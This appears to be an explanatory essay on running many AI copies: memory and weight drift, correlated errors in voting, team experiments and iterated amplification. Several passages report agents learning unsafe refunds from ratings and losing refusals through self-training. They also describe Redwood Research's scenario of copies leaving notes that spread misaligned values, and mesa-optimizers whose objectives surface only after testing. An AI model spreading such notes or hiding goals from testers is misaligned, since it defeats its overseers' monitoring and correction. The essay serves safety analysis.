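In another test, Shao and colleagues let the agent's memories build up over 100 rounds of simulated conversations with customers and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then associated refunds with high ratings. Ten requests give only a coarse measurement, but the case shows how two copies could behave alike for fifty rounds and then diverge because of a single customer.

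*MemEvoBench* (2026) uses similar situations to test agents with persistent memory, giving them a mixture of correct and misleading memories across eight categories of risk. In one example, a user tells a medical assistant that caffeine relieves headaches, and the assistant saves this as a lesson because the user is pleased with the result. An agent whose memory is frozen relies on its training and gives safe advice.

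Agents can also save programs they have written. Shao and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task, such as unpacking a file, and then a similar one where the file might be malicious. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of the saved programs had security flaws. Others were sound, but the agents used them without the necessary checks.

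If copies share their notes, a change in one copy can spread to others. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note encouraging later copies to care about the issue. Some of them do, and write more notes. Only copies that want to influence the future have a reason to write such notes, so the shared memory could come to favour ambitious goals even if very few copies had them at first.

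Redwood Research calls this risk speculative and knows of no clear examples. But it points out that a large codebase or an office chat can serve as shared memory, just as a separate file of notes can. A developer could therefore erase an agent's notes and still leave the important message where the next copy will read it.

### Changes to a copy's own weights

A change in weights affects everything a copy does, and people can't read it as they would a note. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps using a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. Every ten steps, they measured how often each model responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests. The models became less safe gradually, without the sudden change the researchers had seen in the customer-service agent.

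Self-training can weaken a model's safety even when the data contains nothing explicitly harmful. One agent that learned to use a computer by practising harder and harder tasks lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

The lost safety was hard to restore with more training. After some more safety training, one evolved model responded safely to 62.75% of requests, up from 59.5%, but it was still less safe than before it had evolved. Reloading the original weights would have restored its safety completely, but would also have erased everything it had learned while evolving.

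AI products may mostly avoid this problem for now by relying on saved text. Readers commenting on Herd's post tried to work out how ChatGPT personalised its answers in 2025. They noticed that it recalled things from other sessions either clearly or not at all, and that it seemed to use only a few sessions at a time. This suggested that it was retrieving saved text, because they would have expected training on each user's sessions to produce vaguer memories drawn from many of them.

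### What tests of a fresh copy can miss

Developers have a strong commercial reason to build AI that keeps learning after training. Herd compares an AI without lasting memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could follow written instructions but would never get better at the job. A commenter on his post blamed most of language models' puzzling weaknesses on their weights staying fixed after release.

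Meta-learning is training that produces a system which itself learns while it runs. Training favours weights that get the best results, so if information from the early steps of a task helps with the later ones, it favours weights that make the model pick up and use that information. The training algorithm doesn't have to put every useful fact into the weights, because the model can learn some of them during the task. Researchers have used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to produce a network that, they claim, does reinforcement learning of its own.

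After release, what such a system learns depends on what happens to it. Training rewarded it for learning useful things from training tasks, but never evaluated what it would learn from later ones. Repeating whatever earned a good rating is a sensible habit in many jobs, but it led the customer-service agent to give refunds to people who shouldn't have received them.

Shao and colleagues describe the process with the formula

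θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ).

Here θᵢ is the agent after i tasks, including its model, memory, tools and way of working, τᵢ is the record of its next task, and rᵢ is the feedback on that task. Developers test θ₀ before deployment, but after 300 tasks they are running θ₃₀₀, which differs from copy to copy because each has had different tasks and feedback. If each working day could bring any of ten importantly different experiences, a copy could have any of 10³⁰ histories after 30 days, and testers could try only a tiny fraction of them.

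Fast copies would leave testers with even less time. *How large of an army could you make* assumes that copies run at 100 times human speed. At that pace, a copy would do more than eight years of thinking in a month.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) provide the theory behind a more serious version of this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer because it searches for weights that produce good results. If the trained network also searches for ways to achieve some objective of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer. They argue that safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer. A developer could choose a good objective for training and still get a network that pursues a different one.

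The meta-learning argument applies even if the network has no objective of its own, because a copy could learn to give unwarranted refunds by repeating what worked before. Conversely, a mesa-optimizer with a bad objective could be dangerous from its first day, even if every copy stayed identical. Learning makes such an objective harder to detect, because a copy may not learn enough to act on it until after testing has finished.

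Tests of fresh copies would still be useful, because copies that share weights also share many habits, including how they respond to new information. Developers could also train models on long tasks, so that training scores how they use what they learn, and could test copies that have already worked for a month. But Redwood Research argues that such tests could miss problems that emerge only in a deployment much larger than the testing budget. Testers could fill a memory store with artificial notes, but they would struggle to reproduce months of copies reading notes, acting on them and deciding which to keep.

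### Whether an AI can imitate human learning

An AI might be easier to trust if it changed with experience the way a trustworthy person does. Cole Wyeth proposed a safety plan that relies on training AI to imitate humans. Steven Byrnes objected that such an AI might imitate a person as they are at one moment, but not how that person works things out over weeks and months.

Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. In his example, AlphaZero stops training at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and another network trains on records of its progress up to that point. Byrnes was confident that this second network, with its weights fixed, could not keep improving to 3500, a level far beyond any human. It might imitate AlphaZero's moves, but it would lack the learning process that produced better ones.

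Another participant thought that a language model could carry out much of this process in text. It could write down possible positions, estimate how good each one was and revise the estimates after looking further ahead. Training on the revised estimates would then improve the model. Byrnes had no particular objection, because his point was that something would have to update the weights, whether through search or another method.

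Byrnes's safety objection was that this additional learning might change an AI's goals. If an AI learned to play Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts, and then kept training to get a higher score, he expected it to stop being kind very quickly. Even if the original imitation was safe, that would no longer be a reason to trust the resulting AI.

Wyeth replied that he wanted the AI to imitate how people learn as well as what they do, using better methods than those available at the time and without adding a separate objective such as a game score. Training would search a broad family of possible learning processes for one that matched a particular person. Byrnes said this clarified Wyeth's position, but asked why, if it worked, the developer wouldn't simply run a million copies of that person at 100 times normal speed to work on AI safety.

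Wyeth answered that it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do. At 100 times human speed, a copy would reach that age in ten years. In a later post, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he wrote that even a digital emulation of a person's brain would tend to drift from the original. It would have to keep studying the person just to maintain a perfect understanding of their goals.

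Byrnes's objection is convincing for systems that learn by pursuing some other reward after their initial training. Wyeth's approach avoids that danger, but depends on a training method that does not yet exist. Even if it worked, the copies would change as people do, and a person who was trustworthy at the start could make very different choices after centuries of separate experience.

### Copies that influence one another

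Copies that work together may become more alike, though not necessarily in ways their developers expect. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of agents that all used the same language model. In each round of a game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could remember the last five rounds it had played but didn't know that it belonged to a larger group.

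Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. This happened with all four models tested, although one took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. Different groups using the same model could settle on different letters.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, and testing individual agents before they had interacted didn't always show why. In a simpler game with only Q and M, new agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance over 10,000 trials. But they responded differently to equivalent experiences. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. One that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, chose Q next in only 45.1%. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56.3% of the time overall, and M was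 more likely to become the group's convention.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the other letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. The share of the group needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% result came from a group of 48, so one such agent was enough.

Real groups of copies would have longer memories and far more complicated work than those in the experiment, and agreement on a letter is harmless. The experiment still matters for a workforce because it shows how interaction can produce a preference that a new copy doesn't have. Two groups with the same weights could each become more uniform while diverging from each other and from the AI that the developer tested.

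### What it costs to limit divergence

The most direct remedy is to restart copies regularly from a saved version that the developer has tested. To remove everything the copies have learned, the developer must also restore the notes and weights and control access to shared files and conversations. Redwood Research lists clearing memories and returning to earlier weights among its possible countermeasures.

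Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of learning something harmful, and never forgets it. After 30 days, about 3% of the copies would be affected. Restarting every copy from the snapshot at the end of each day would keep the share from rising much above 0.1%. Copies would still learn harmful things just as often, but they would have less than a day to act on each one. Restarts would not fix a flaw already in the snapshot or undo damage a copy had done earlier.

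The main drawback of restarting a copy is that it has to relearn its work. If a copy needs an hour to catch up, restarting it every eight-hour working day uses 12.5% of its time, while restarting it every five working days uses 2.5%. Detailed notes could help it catch up faster, but they might also bring back the experience that the restart was meant to remove. Some of what a copy learns on a difficult project may be hard to put into notes.

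A developer could reduce this cost by letting one copy gain a month of experience, testing it thoroughly and starting many new copies from that point. The new copies would all have that useful experience, and the tests would apply to their starting state, but the developer would have to repeat the tests for each new snapshot. Redwood Research notes that regular testing during deployment takes substantial resources, and that the staff who do it may already be busy with the next model. Starting every copy from the same experienced copy would also spread its mistakes and reduce the benefits of different points of view.

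Short episodes prevent much of the divergence between copies, because they leave each copy little time to drift or accumulate misleading experience. The tree of assistants uses the shortest episodes, so its copies can't develop the understanding that a copy could build up over months on one research project.

A developer could also let experienced copies keep working while new ones monitor them. A monitor that can't read the workers' memories won't be influenced by them, but it may miss a harmful action because it doesn't know the background. It also costs more to run, since it can't reuse the workers' computation. New copies could inspect the memories, though Redwood Research warns that a copy might be persuaded by a harmful idea and choose not to report it. Keeping memories in ordinary text makes them easier for people to check, but could make an AI less competitive with systems that use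 more efficient formats. Redwood Research still thinks that using the AI to look for problems, testing it throughout deployment and adding monitors without memory could remove much of the risk without reducing performance much.

Merging what copies have learned preserves more of their experience. Copies could contribute to a shared set of notes, or the developer could train a new version every few days on everything they had done. This would make the copies alike again, though not necessarily like the original. If one copy added a harmful lesson, merging could pass it on to all the others. The developer could limit this by dividing 450,000 copies into ten groups with separate memories, so that a bad note would reach at most 45,000 of them. But each group would then have to discover useful lessons for itself.

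Combining changes to the weights is harder to control. With n copies that started from the same weights W, the simplest method is to average their changes:

W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n,

where Δᵢ is the change that copy i made. If only one copy in a thousand learned something, its change becomes a thousandth of its original size. This might remove a rare harmful habit, but it could also erase a discovery that only one copy had made. Habits that most copies had acquired would largely survive the averaging, including any harmful ones they had learned from similar experiences. The merged model would be a new set of weights that no one had tested, so the developer would need to test it before using it as the next snapshot.

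## What many parallel copies add up to

Developers who restart or merge copies keep them alike, which makes the copies easier to trust but more likely to make the same mistakes. How much this limits them depends on how they share their work. On separate tasks, a million copies can do a million times as much as one. If they all vote on the same question, they may do little better than a handful. If they all work on one project, most of them may spend their time waiting for the others.

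### The effective number of copies

Suppose N copies estimate the same quantity and someone averages their answers. Each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation r. The error of the average then has variance

σ²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

If the copies were fully independent, an average over N_eff of them would have variance σ²/N_eff. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of copies:

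N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Every copy counts in full when r is 0, and all the copies together count as one when r is 1, because they make the same error. In between, N_eff can't rise above 1/r, however many copies are run. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with r = 0.1, which is equivalent to about ten independent voters. A million copies with the same correlation are also equivalent to about ten, and would need a correlation below 0.01 to be equivalent to a hundred.

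The formula applies to averaging and voting. For votes, r is the correlation between one copy being wrong and another being wrong. The formula doesn't apply when copies divide up separate tasks, because they aren't answering the same question.

It may seem odd that copies' errors correlate at all, since each copy chooses its tokens independently. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, explain this by splitting each error into parts. When copy k answers question j, its error is

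μ + c_j + u_jk,

where μ is the model's overall bias, c_j is the extra error that all copies share on that question, and u_jk is the copy's own deviation. Averaging removes only the last part. If A is the variance of the shared error from question to question and B is the variance of the copies' own deviations, then r = A/(A + B).

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 models with 3 to 72 billion weights on 529 questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 copies equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and averaged zero, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but left their shared error almost unchanged.

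These models were fairly small, and r also depends on the questions. A test that mixes questions a model handles well with others it gets badly wrong will produce a high r, even if the copies behave as before. A human-level AI could have a lower r on its own work, but only if its mistakes came mostly from chance.

### Measurements on copies of one model

Other tasks give somewhat lower correlations. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models attempt each school maths problem 32 times. The correlations between attempts were about 0.45 to 0.6, so the 32 attempts were equivalent to 1.7 to 2.1 independent ones. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 79.2% of the time on single attempts and 81.9% of the time by majority vote. If its errors had been independent, the vote would have been right almost every time.

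Copies that check work are no more independent than copies that produce it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The correlation between ratings showed no apparent relation to the model's size, so there is little reason to expect larger models to avoid the problem.

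Developers can try to make copies differ by giving them different instructions. Yu and colleagues wrote eight prompts for each kind of task, such as one asking for an algebraic solution and another asking for an estimate. The varied prompts reduced the correlation in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, by an average of 16%. A reduction of that size would raise the ceiling for Qwen2.5-7B only from 1.7 to about 2. The changes in voting accuracy were small and mixed. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling some voters to start with small cases and others to work backwards did not help on competition mathematics.

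The effective number alone doesn't determine how well a vote will do. Suppose each copy of a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the rest, for an average of 75%. The correlation between copies is 0.12, so the effective number never exceeds about eight, however many copies are run. But each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so the majority of a million copies will practically always be right.

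Now suppose each copy has an 82.5% chance on four fifths of the questions and a 45% chance on the others. The average accuracy is still 75% and the correlation is still 0.12, but the million copies now vote for the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions. *Odds Law* states the general result: as the number of voters grows, the error rate of the vote approaches the share of questions on which a single voter is wrong more often than right. (This is for questions with two possible answers.)

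*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes the related point that 1/r alone does not cap what a majority vote can gain. Voting also works better on open-ended questions than the formula suggests. According to *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a correct minority can win if the wrong copies scatter over many answers. If 30% of copies are right and the other 70% are spread over dozens of wrong answers, the correct answer still gets the most votes.

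### Whether other models would help

A developer could add models from other companies to the vote, but their errors correlate too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. That baseline is low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

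Models from the same company made more of the same errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across different companies and designs. If that trend continues, the best AI systems may be the least able to check each other independently.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Together they were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

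Kohli's corresponding effective number for human annotators was 5.8. That comparison favours people, because the test took the majority view of 100 annotators as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as right.

The table collects these measurements.

| Who answered | Task | Correlation | Answers pooled | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Rough estimates | 0.906 | 30 | 1.1 |
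| Different models | Rough estimates | 0.591 | 30 | 1.65 |
| Copies of one model | School maths | 0.45–0.6 | 32 | 1.7–2.1 |
| Copies of one model | Rating items | 0.50–0.93 | 10 | 1.07–1.81 |
| Nine models from seven companies | Judging inferences | 0.391 | 9 | 2.2 |

Mixing models makes a team's members less correlated, but it may also bring in weaker ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five similarly accurate models made errors 6.6% smaller than teams built from only one of those models. None of their mixtures improved on the most accurate model.

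### Whether copies have the same ideas

Research also needs copies to come up with different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They scored how similar the responses were, with 1 for identical meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

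Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores overstate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without a set of human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell whether that excess is unusual.

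They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but others compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and different prompts reliably produced more variety.

This suggests that a workforce of copies can think of less obvious ideas, but that few copies will pursue them unprompted. If 80% of a thousand copies start with the most obvious hypothesis, about 800 will duplicate one another's work. A coordinator could avoid much of this duplication by listing the hypotheses and assigning each to a few copies, but that wouldn't help with a hypothesis that none of the copies can think of.

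### When one correct copy is enough

Voting throws away a correct answer that only a few copies find. If someone can check the answers, one success is enough. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 1%, 300 attempts succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

In 2024, results of this kind raised hopes for what large numbers of copies could do. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reviews that work. Brown and colleagues showed that sampling a model repeatedly raised accuracy at a measurable rate, and Li and colleagues reported that votes kept improving as they added agents. But Chen and colleagues found that a larger vote could do worse than a smaller one. This happens when a test contains many questions that a copy usually gets wrong, because adding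 votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy can differ between voting on answers and checking them. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a perfect checker choosing among their answers would have reached that score. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because 15 random guessers would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time if the questions had four options each.

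Many copies are therefore most useful on tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably. A program can run tests on code or verify a formal proof far faster than a copy can write either. But the program can't distinguish a good research plan from a plausible bad one, and if copies of the same AI check the plan, they may approve errors they would have made themselves.

### Dividing one project

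Copies that work on different parts of a project don't need to have independent errors. Their problem is that some parts have to wait for others. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the resulting limit in 1967. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and N copies can share the rest perfectly, they finish

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one copy. With 5% of the work in sequence, 100 copies are about 17 times as fast and 1,000 are 19.6 times as fast. No number of copies can make the project go more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

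This limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies to a single project of fixed size. A developer with a million copies can start thousands of projects, each using far fewer copies. The law matters most when progress depends on one result, such as a working safety method that developers need before training the next model.

Faster copies can shorten the sequential part of a project, which can't be divided among copies, as *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post about what happens once developers have trained an AGI, points out. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, a thousand chips could run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are each 30 times as fast. If 5% of a project's work were sequential, the fast copies would finish it in about 1/29 of the time the slower ones would take, despite their lower total output. If network delays made the fast copies only five times as fast,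 they would still finish in about a fifth of the time.

That assumes the sequential work consists of thinking. If a copy is waiting for a chemical reaction or for another model to finish training, extra speed doesn't help.

### Diminishing returns to parallel research

Research has no fixed size, so economists who study growth usually describe it differently. They assume that the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers raised to some power λ:

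progress ∝ N^λ.

A λ below 1 means each additional researcher adds less than the one before, for instance because two teams make the same discovery. If λ is 0.5, a million copies achieve a thousand times as much as one copy. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, in which twice as many copies do twice as much work, corresponds to a λ of 1.

The table shows what different numbers of copies are worth compared with one copy. For voting, the figures are effective numbers.

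| How the copies share the work | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Research with λ = 0.75 | 178 | 31,600 |
| Research with λ = 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| One project with 5% sequential work | 19.6 | 20 |
| Voting or averaging with r = 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |

The gain over today's research is smaller, because people are already doing research. Suppose 7 million human-equivalents, as many as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, joined the 200,000 people an earlier forecast assumed were working on AI. The workforce would then be 36 times as large. Progress would be about 15 times as fast if λ is 0.75 and 6 times as fast if it is 0.5.

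The evidence for any particular value of λ is weak. It comes mainly from comparing the number of researchers with the pace of technical progress over several decades. Over that time, discoveries may also have become harder or easier to make. A common model therefore includes the level of technology, A, and a second exponent, φ:

dA/dt ∝ N^λ A^φ.

If technology improves at a steady rate g while the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, the model requires

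λ / (1 − φ) = g / n.

The data then determine only this ratio. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%. Those rates are consistent with parallel research having no diminishing returns (λ = 1) while discoveries keep getting harder (φ = −1). They are equally consistent with λ = 0.5 and discoveries staying just as hard (φ = 0). A sudden millionfold increase in researchers would initially make progress a million times as fast in the first case, but a thousand times as fast in the second.

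Human data may also be a poor guide to copies. When a field expands quickly, it may have to hire less able people, which makes the returns look worse than they would be for copies of one good researcher. But if copies tend to have the same ideas, they would duplicate more work than people do. No field has gained a million researchers at once, so applying any exponent from human history to copies means extrapolating far beyond the growth it was estimated from.

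### Teams of agents in practice

Experiments with AI agents can measure some of this directly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, all with equal computing budgets, in 260 combinations of model, test and organisation.

Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent scored 34.9% on average, while a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. One agent could search regulatory filings while others looked at different sources.

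On a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the messages among the agents used up the budget.

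Differences on other tests were smaller. Teams did 2–15% worse on software engineering, although each of those scores comes from only 20 problems. In general, adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. But the experiment tested whether to split a fixed budget among several agents, while a developer with a million copies has a much larger budget and wants to know what the additional copies contribute. The results therefore don't show that teams of human-level copies would be pointless. The statistical model that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to their results also explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

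In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build the same web applications, such as an online shop or a library system. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. For most of the eight applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose when there were more.

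Beyond about eight agents, tokens per agent rose, so doubling the team more than doubled the tokens needed to build the same application. Wu and colleagues attribute this to coordination. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so eight agents have 28 and 32 have 496. The measurements cover only tokens, so a larger team might still have finished sooner or written better software. When Wu and colleagues limited communication and routed most of it through a coordinator, quality and token use were comparable with other systems, but the work took longer.

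Discussion can also remove the variety that makes a team useful. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly using small models. On difficult maths problems with numerical answers, 30 agents that couldn't see one another's answers produced about as much variety as six fully independent agents. After they debated, this fell to the equivalent of 1.8. On hard multiple-choice questions, the agents agreed so closely from the start that 30 debating agents produced no more variety than one.

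Individual agents did improve during the debates. But they improved about as much when Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the other agents' answers with answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that most of the gain came from trying again. Bertalanič and Fortuna also cite 2025 work by Qian and colleagues, in which the benefits levelled off as teams grew to more than 1,000 agents.

### A thousand identical experts

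People who expect a great deal from copying sometimes imagine running many copies of John von Neumann, a mathematician who also made major contributions to physics, economics and computing. In one forum exchange, a critic objected that groups achieve more than individuals because their members specialise. A thousand identical von Neumanns would all know the same things, so most would have to retrain before they were much use.

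Steven Byrnes replied that they could do so. If one von Neumann wanted to build a chemical factory, he could make a dozen copies of himself and have one study chemical engineering for a few months, another accounting and a third industrial automation. Common specialities would cost even less, because someone would already be selling a copy that had learned accounting. Byrnes thinks the core of intelligence is the ability to work out things one doesn't yet know, so an AI that could replace human workers would have to be good at retraining anyway.

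The critic agreed that the copies could specialise but expected this to take time, so the copies would not transform society at once. Byrnes was thinking of a delay of a couple of years, and thought even a few years would make little difference. By the end, they disagreed more about how long a delay would have to be to matter than about what copies could do.

Another objection is that identical experts may share blind spots. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* raised this about the post's estimate of 1.6 million copies, and Cole Wyeth suggested that human groups probably gain a lot from the diversity of their members. Having the copies learn different subjects would not necessarily solve this. A copy that studied accounting and one that studied chemistry would know different things, but both may reason badly about probabilities or trust the same kind of faulty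 argument.

Byrnes would address any built-in weakness by training new AIs from scratch with different settings or designs, though he suspects that this kind of diversity matters little. Measurements on current models give some reason to doubt both that this would fix the weakness and that diversity matters little. Models from different companies still share many errors, which greatly reduces the value of a second opinion. But changing a prompt or choosing another company's model is a much smaller intervention than giving a copy months of separate experience, and the experiments above did not test how much such experience would reduce the correlation between errors.

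The two objections concern different kinds of work. Specialised copies can probably build the factory, since each mostly needs to do its own part well. They are less suited to checking the design for dangers no one has thought of, because a reviewer helps there only by noticing what the others missed.

Byrnes also suspected that one AI that learned all the subjects in turn would do better than a team of a dozen specialists, because it could connect the subjects itself. This would favour fewer copies with more experience each, although learning the subjects one after another would take longer.

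### Sharing what one copy learns

If the developer turns what one copy learns at work into a change to the weights, the same change works in every other copy with those weights, an advantage that human teams lack. If a new tool takes 40 hours to learn, a million copies learning it separately would need 40 million hours in total. The developer could instead train on one copy's experience and send the result to all of them.

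*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* uses this argument to predict that copies of one AI will work together better than people do. A commenter objected that training a model on one task makes it slightly worse at others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If a million copies each learned something different, a developer might not be able to combine all the changes in one model without losing much of what each copy had learned.

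Another commenter replied that developers already combine updates from thousands of chips whenever they train a large model. He described copies that do their ordinary work and occasionally send a difficult or surprising example to a central group of a few thousand chips. Those chips train continuously on the examples and send out small updates, so few copies are more than a few hours out of date. The post's author expected even less traffic, because most of what copies do isn't worth remembering. For example, a copy that searches part of a problem and finds nothing can report this in a sentence.

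The reply is convincing for copies that share one general-purpose model, but the objector's wider point was that specialists would perform better. He argued that a model trained only on genetic sequences would predict them better than a model of the same size also trained on computer code. Once the specialists' weights differ, an update for one may not work in another. A developer can still share updates among all the genetics models and, separately, among all the programming models.

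Sharing updates improves the average copy without making the copies more independent of one another. A developer who wants useful second opinions would have to leave some copies out of the updates and accept that they will be worse at the job.

Another commenter asked whether a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 could together be as smart as GPT-7. He thought that, so far, they could not. Combining several calls to a model had brought modest improvements and needed carefully designed procedures. He expected groups of human-level copies to resemble human organisations, which can do far more work than one person but are not much smarter than their best members.

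## How amplification uses copies

Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, trains a new model on the work of a group of copies, so that each copy of the new model can do alone what previously took the whole group. He designed it for tasks that lack a good source of training data, such as questions that are too hard for people to answer. By contrast, a developer can train a Go program by checking who won, and can train an image classifier on labels that people supply.

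### The algorithm

Iterated amplification gets its training data from a person, H, working with several copies of the current model, M. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, one round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and writes a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of M answers the smaller question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
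3. H combines what the copies found into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer collects many questions with their final answers, and trains M to go straight from the question to the answer.

The last step is distillation, after which the improved M replaces the old one and the cycle starts again. Each round may make M only slightly better, but H then has better assistants and can take on harder questions.

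Answering every training question this way would take far too much of H's time. Christiano and colleagues therefore train another model to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, and use it in place of H most of the time. They expect this model to need much less data than M because it never has to solve a whole problem. But H will see new kinds of answers as M improves, so the developer has to keep collecting H's decisions throughout training.

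AlphaZero, the chess program in Byrnes's example, learned in a similar loop. It searched many moves ahead, then trained its network to choose the moves the search found. The rules of chess determine who has won, so the search always had a goal. Iterated amplification has no such outside check, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and weighs the replies. OpenAI, where Christiano and his co-authors worked, says AlphaZero's kind of training reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one up.

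### One question through two rounds

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Suppose the model can look up facts about existing tram lines but can't estimate what a new one would cost.

In the first round, H gets the question "What would design A cost to build?" H asks one copy which existing lines are most similar, another what those lines cost per kilometre, and a third how design A differs from them. The copies reply that similar lines cost £40 million per kilometre, and that design A is 20 kilometres long and needs a tunnel costing an extra £200 million. H multiplies £40 million by 20, adds £200 million for the tunnel and answers £1 billion. After H has answered thousands of questions like this about different projects, the developer trains the model to produce such an estimate in one step.

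In the second round, H gets a harder question, "Which design would cost the city less overall?" H asks one copy for the cost of design A, another for the cost of design B, and a third how much disruption each would cause. The new model answers each cost question in a single call, although each took H and three copies in the first round. H then puts a value in pounds on a year of closed streets and picks a design. Training on many such answers teaches the next model some of H's judgement about disruption as well as the arithmetic. In a third round, H could ask that model about total cost and use the remaining questions to ask who would use each system and what might go wrong.

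### HCH

Suppose distillation worked perfectly and the rounds went on forever. The model would then answer every question exactly as H would with that same model to consult. If H(q, M) is the human's answer to question q with access to M, then

M(q) = H(q, M).

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls this ideal HCH, an acronym that contains itself. He imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers each question as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on.

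If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the questions get passed on forever and nobody does any work. A reader of Christiano's post suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can and split only the questions that are too complicated. He could also send a count of how many times the original question had been split.

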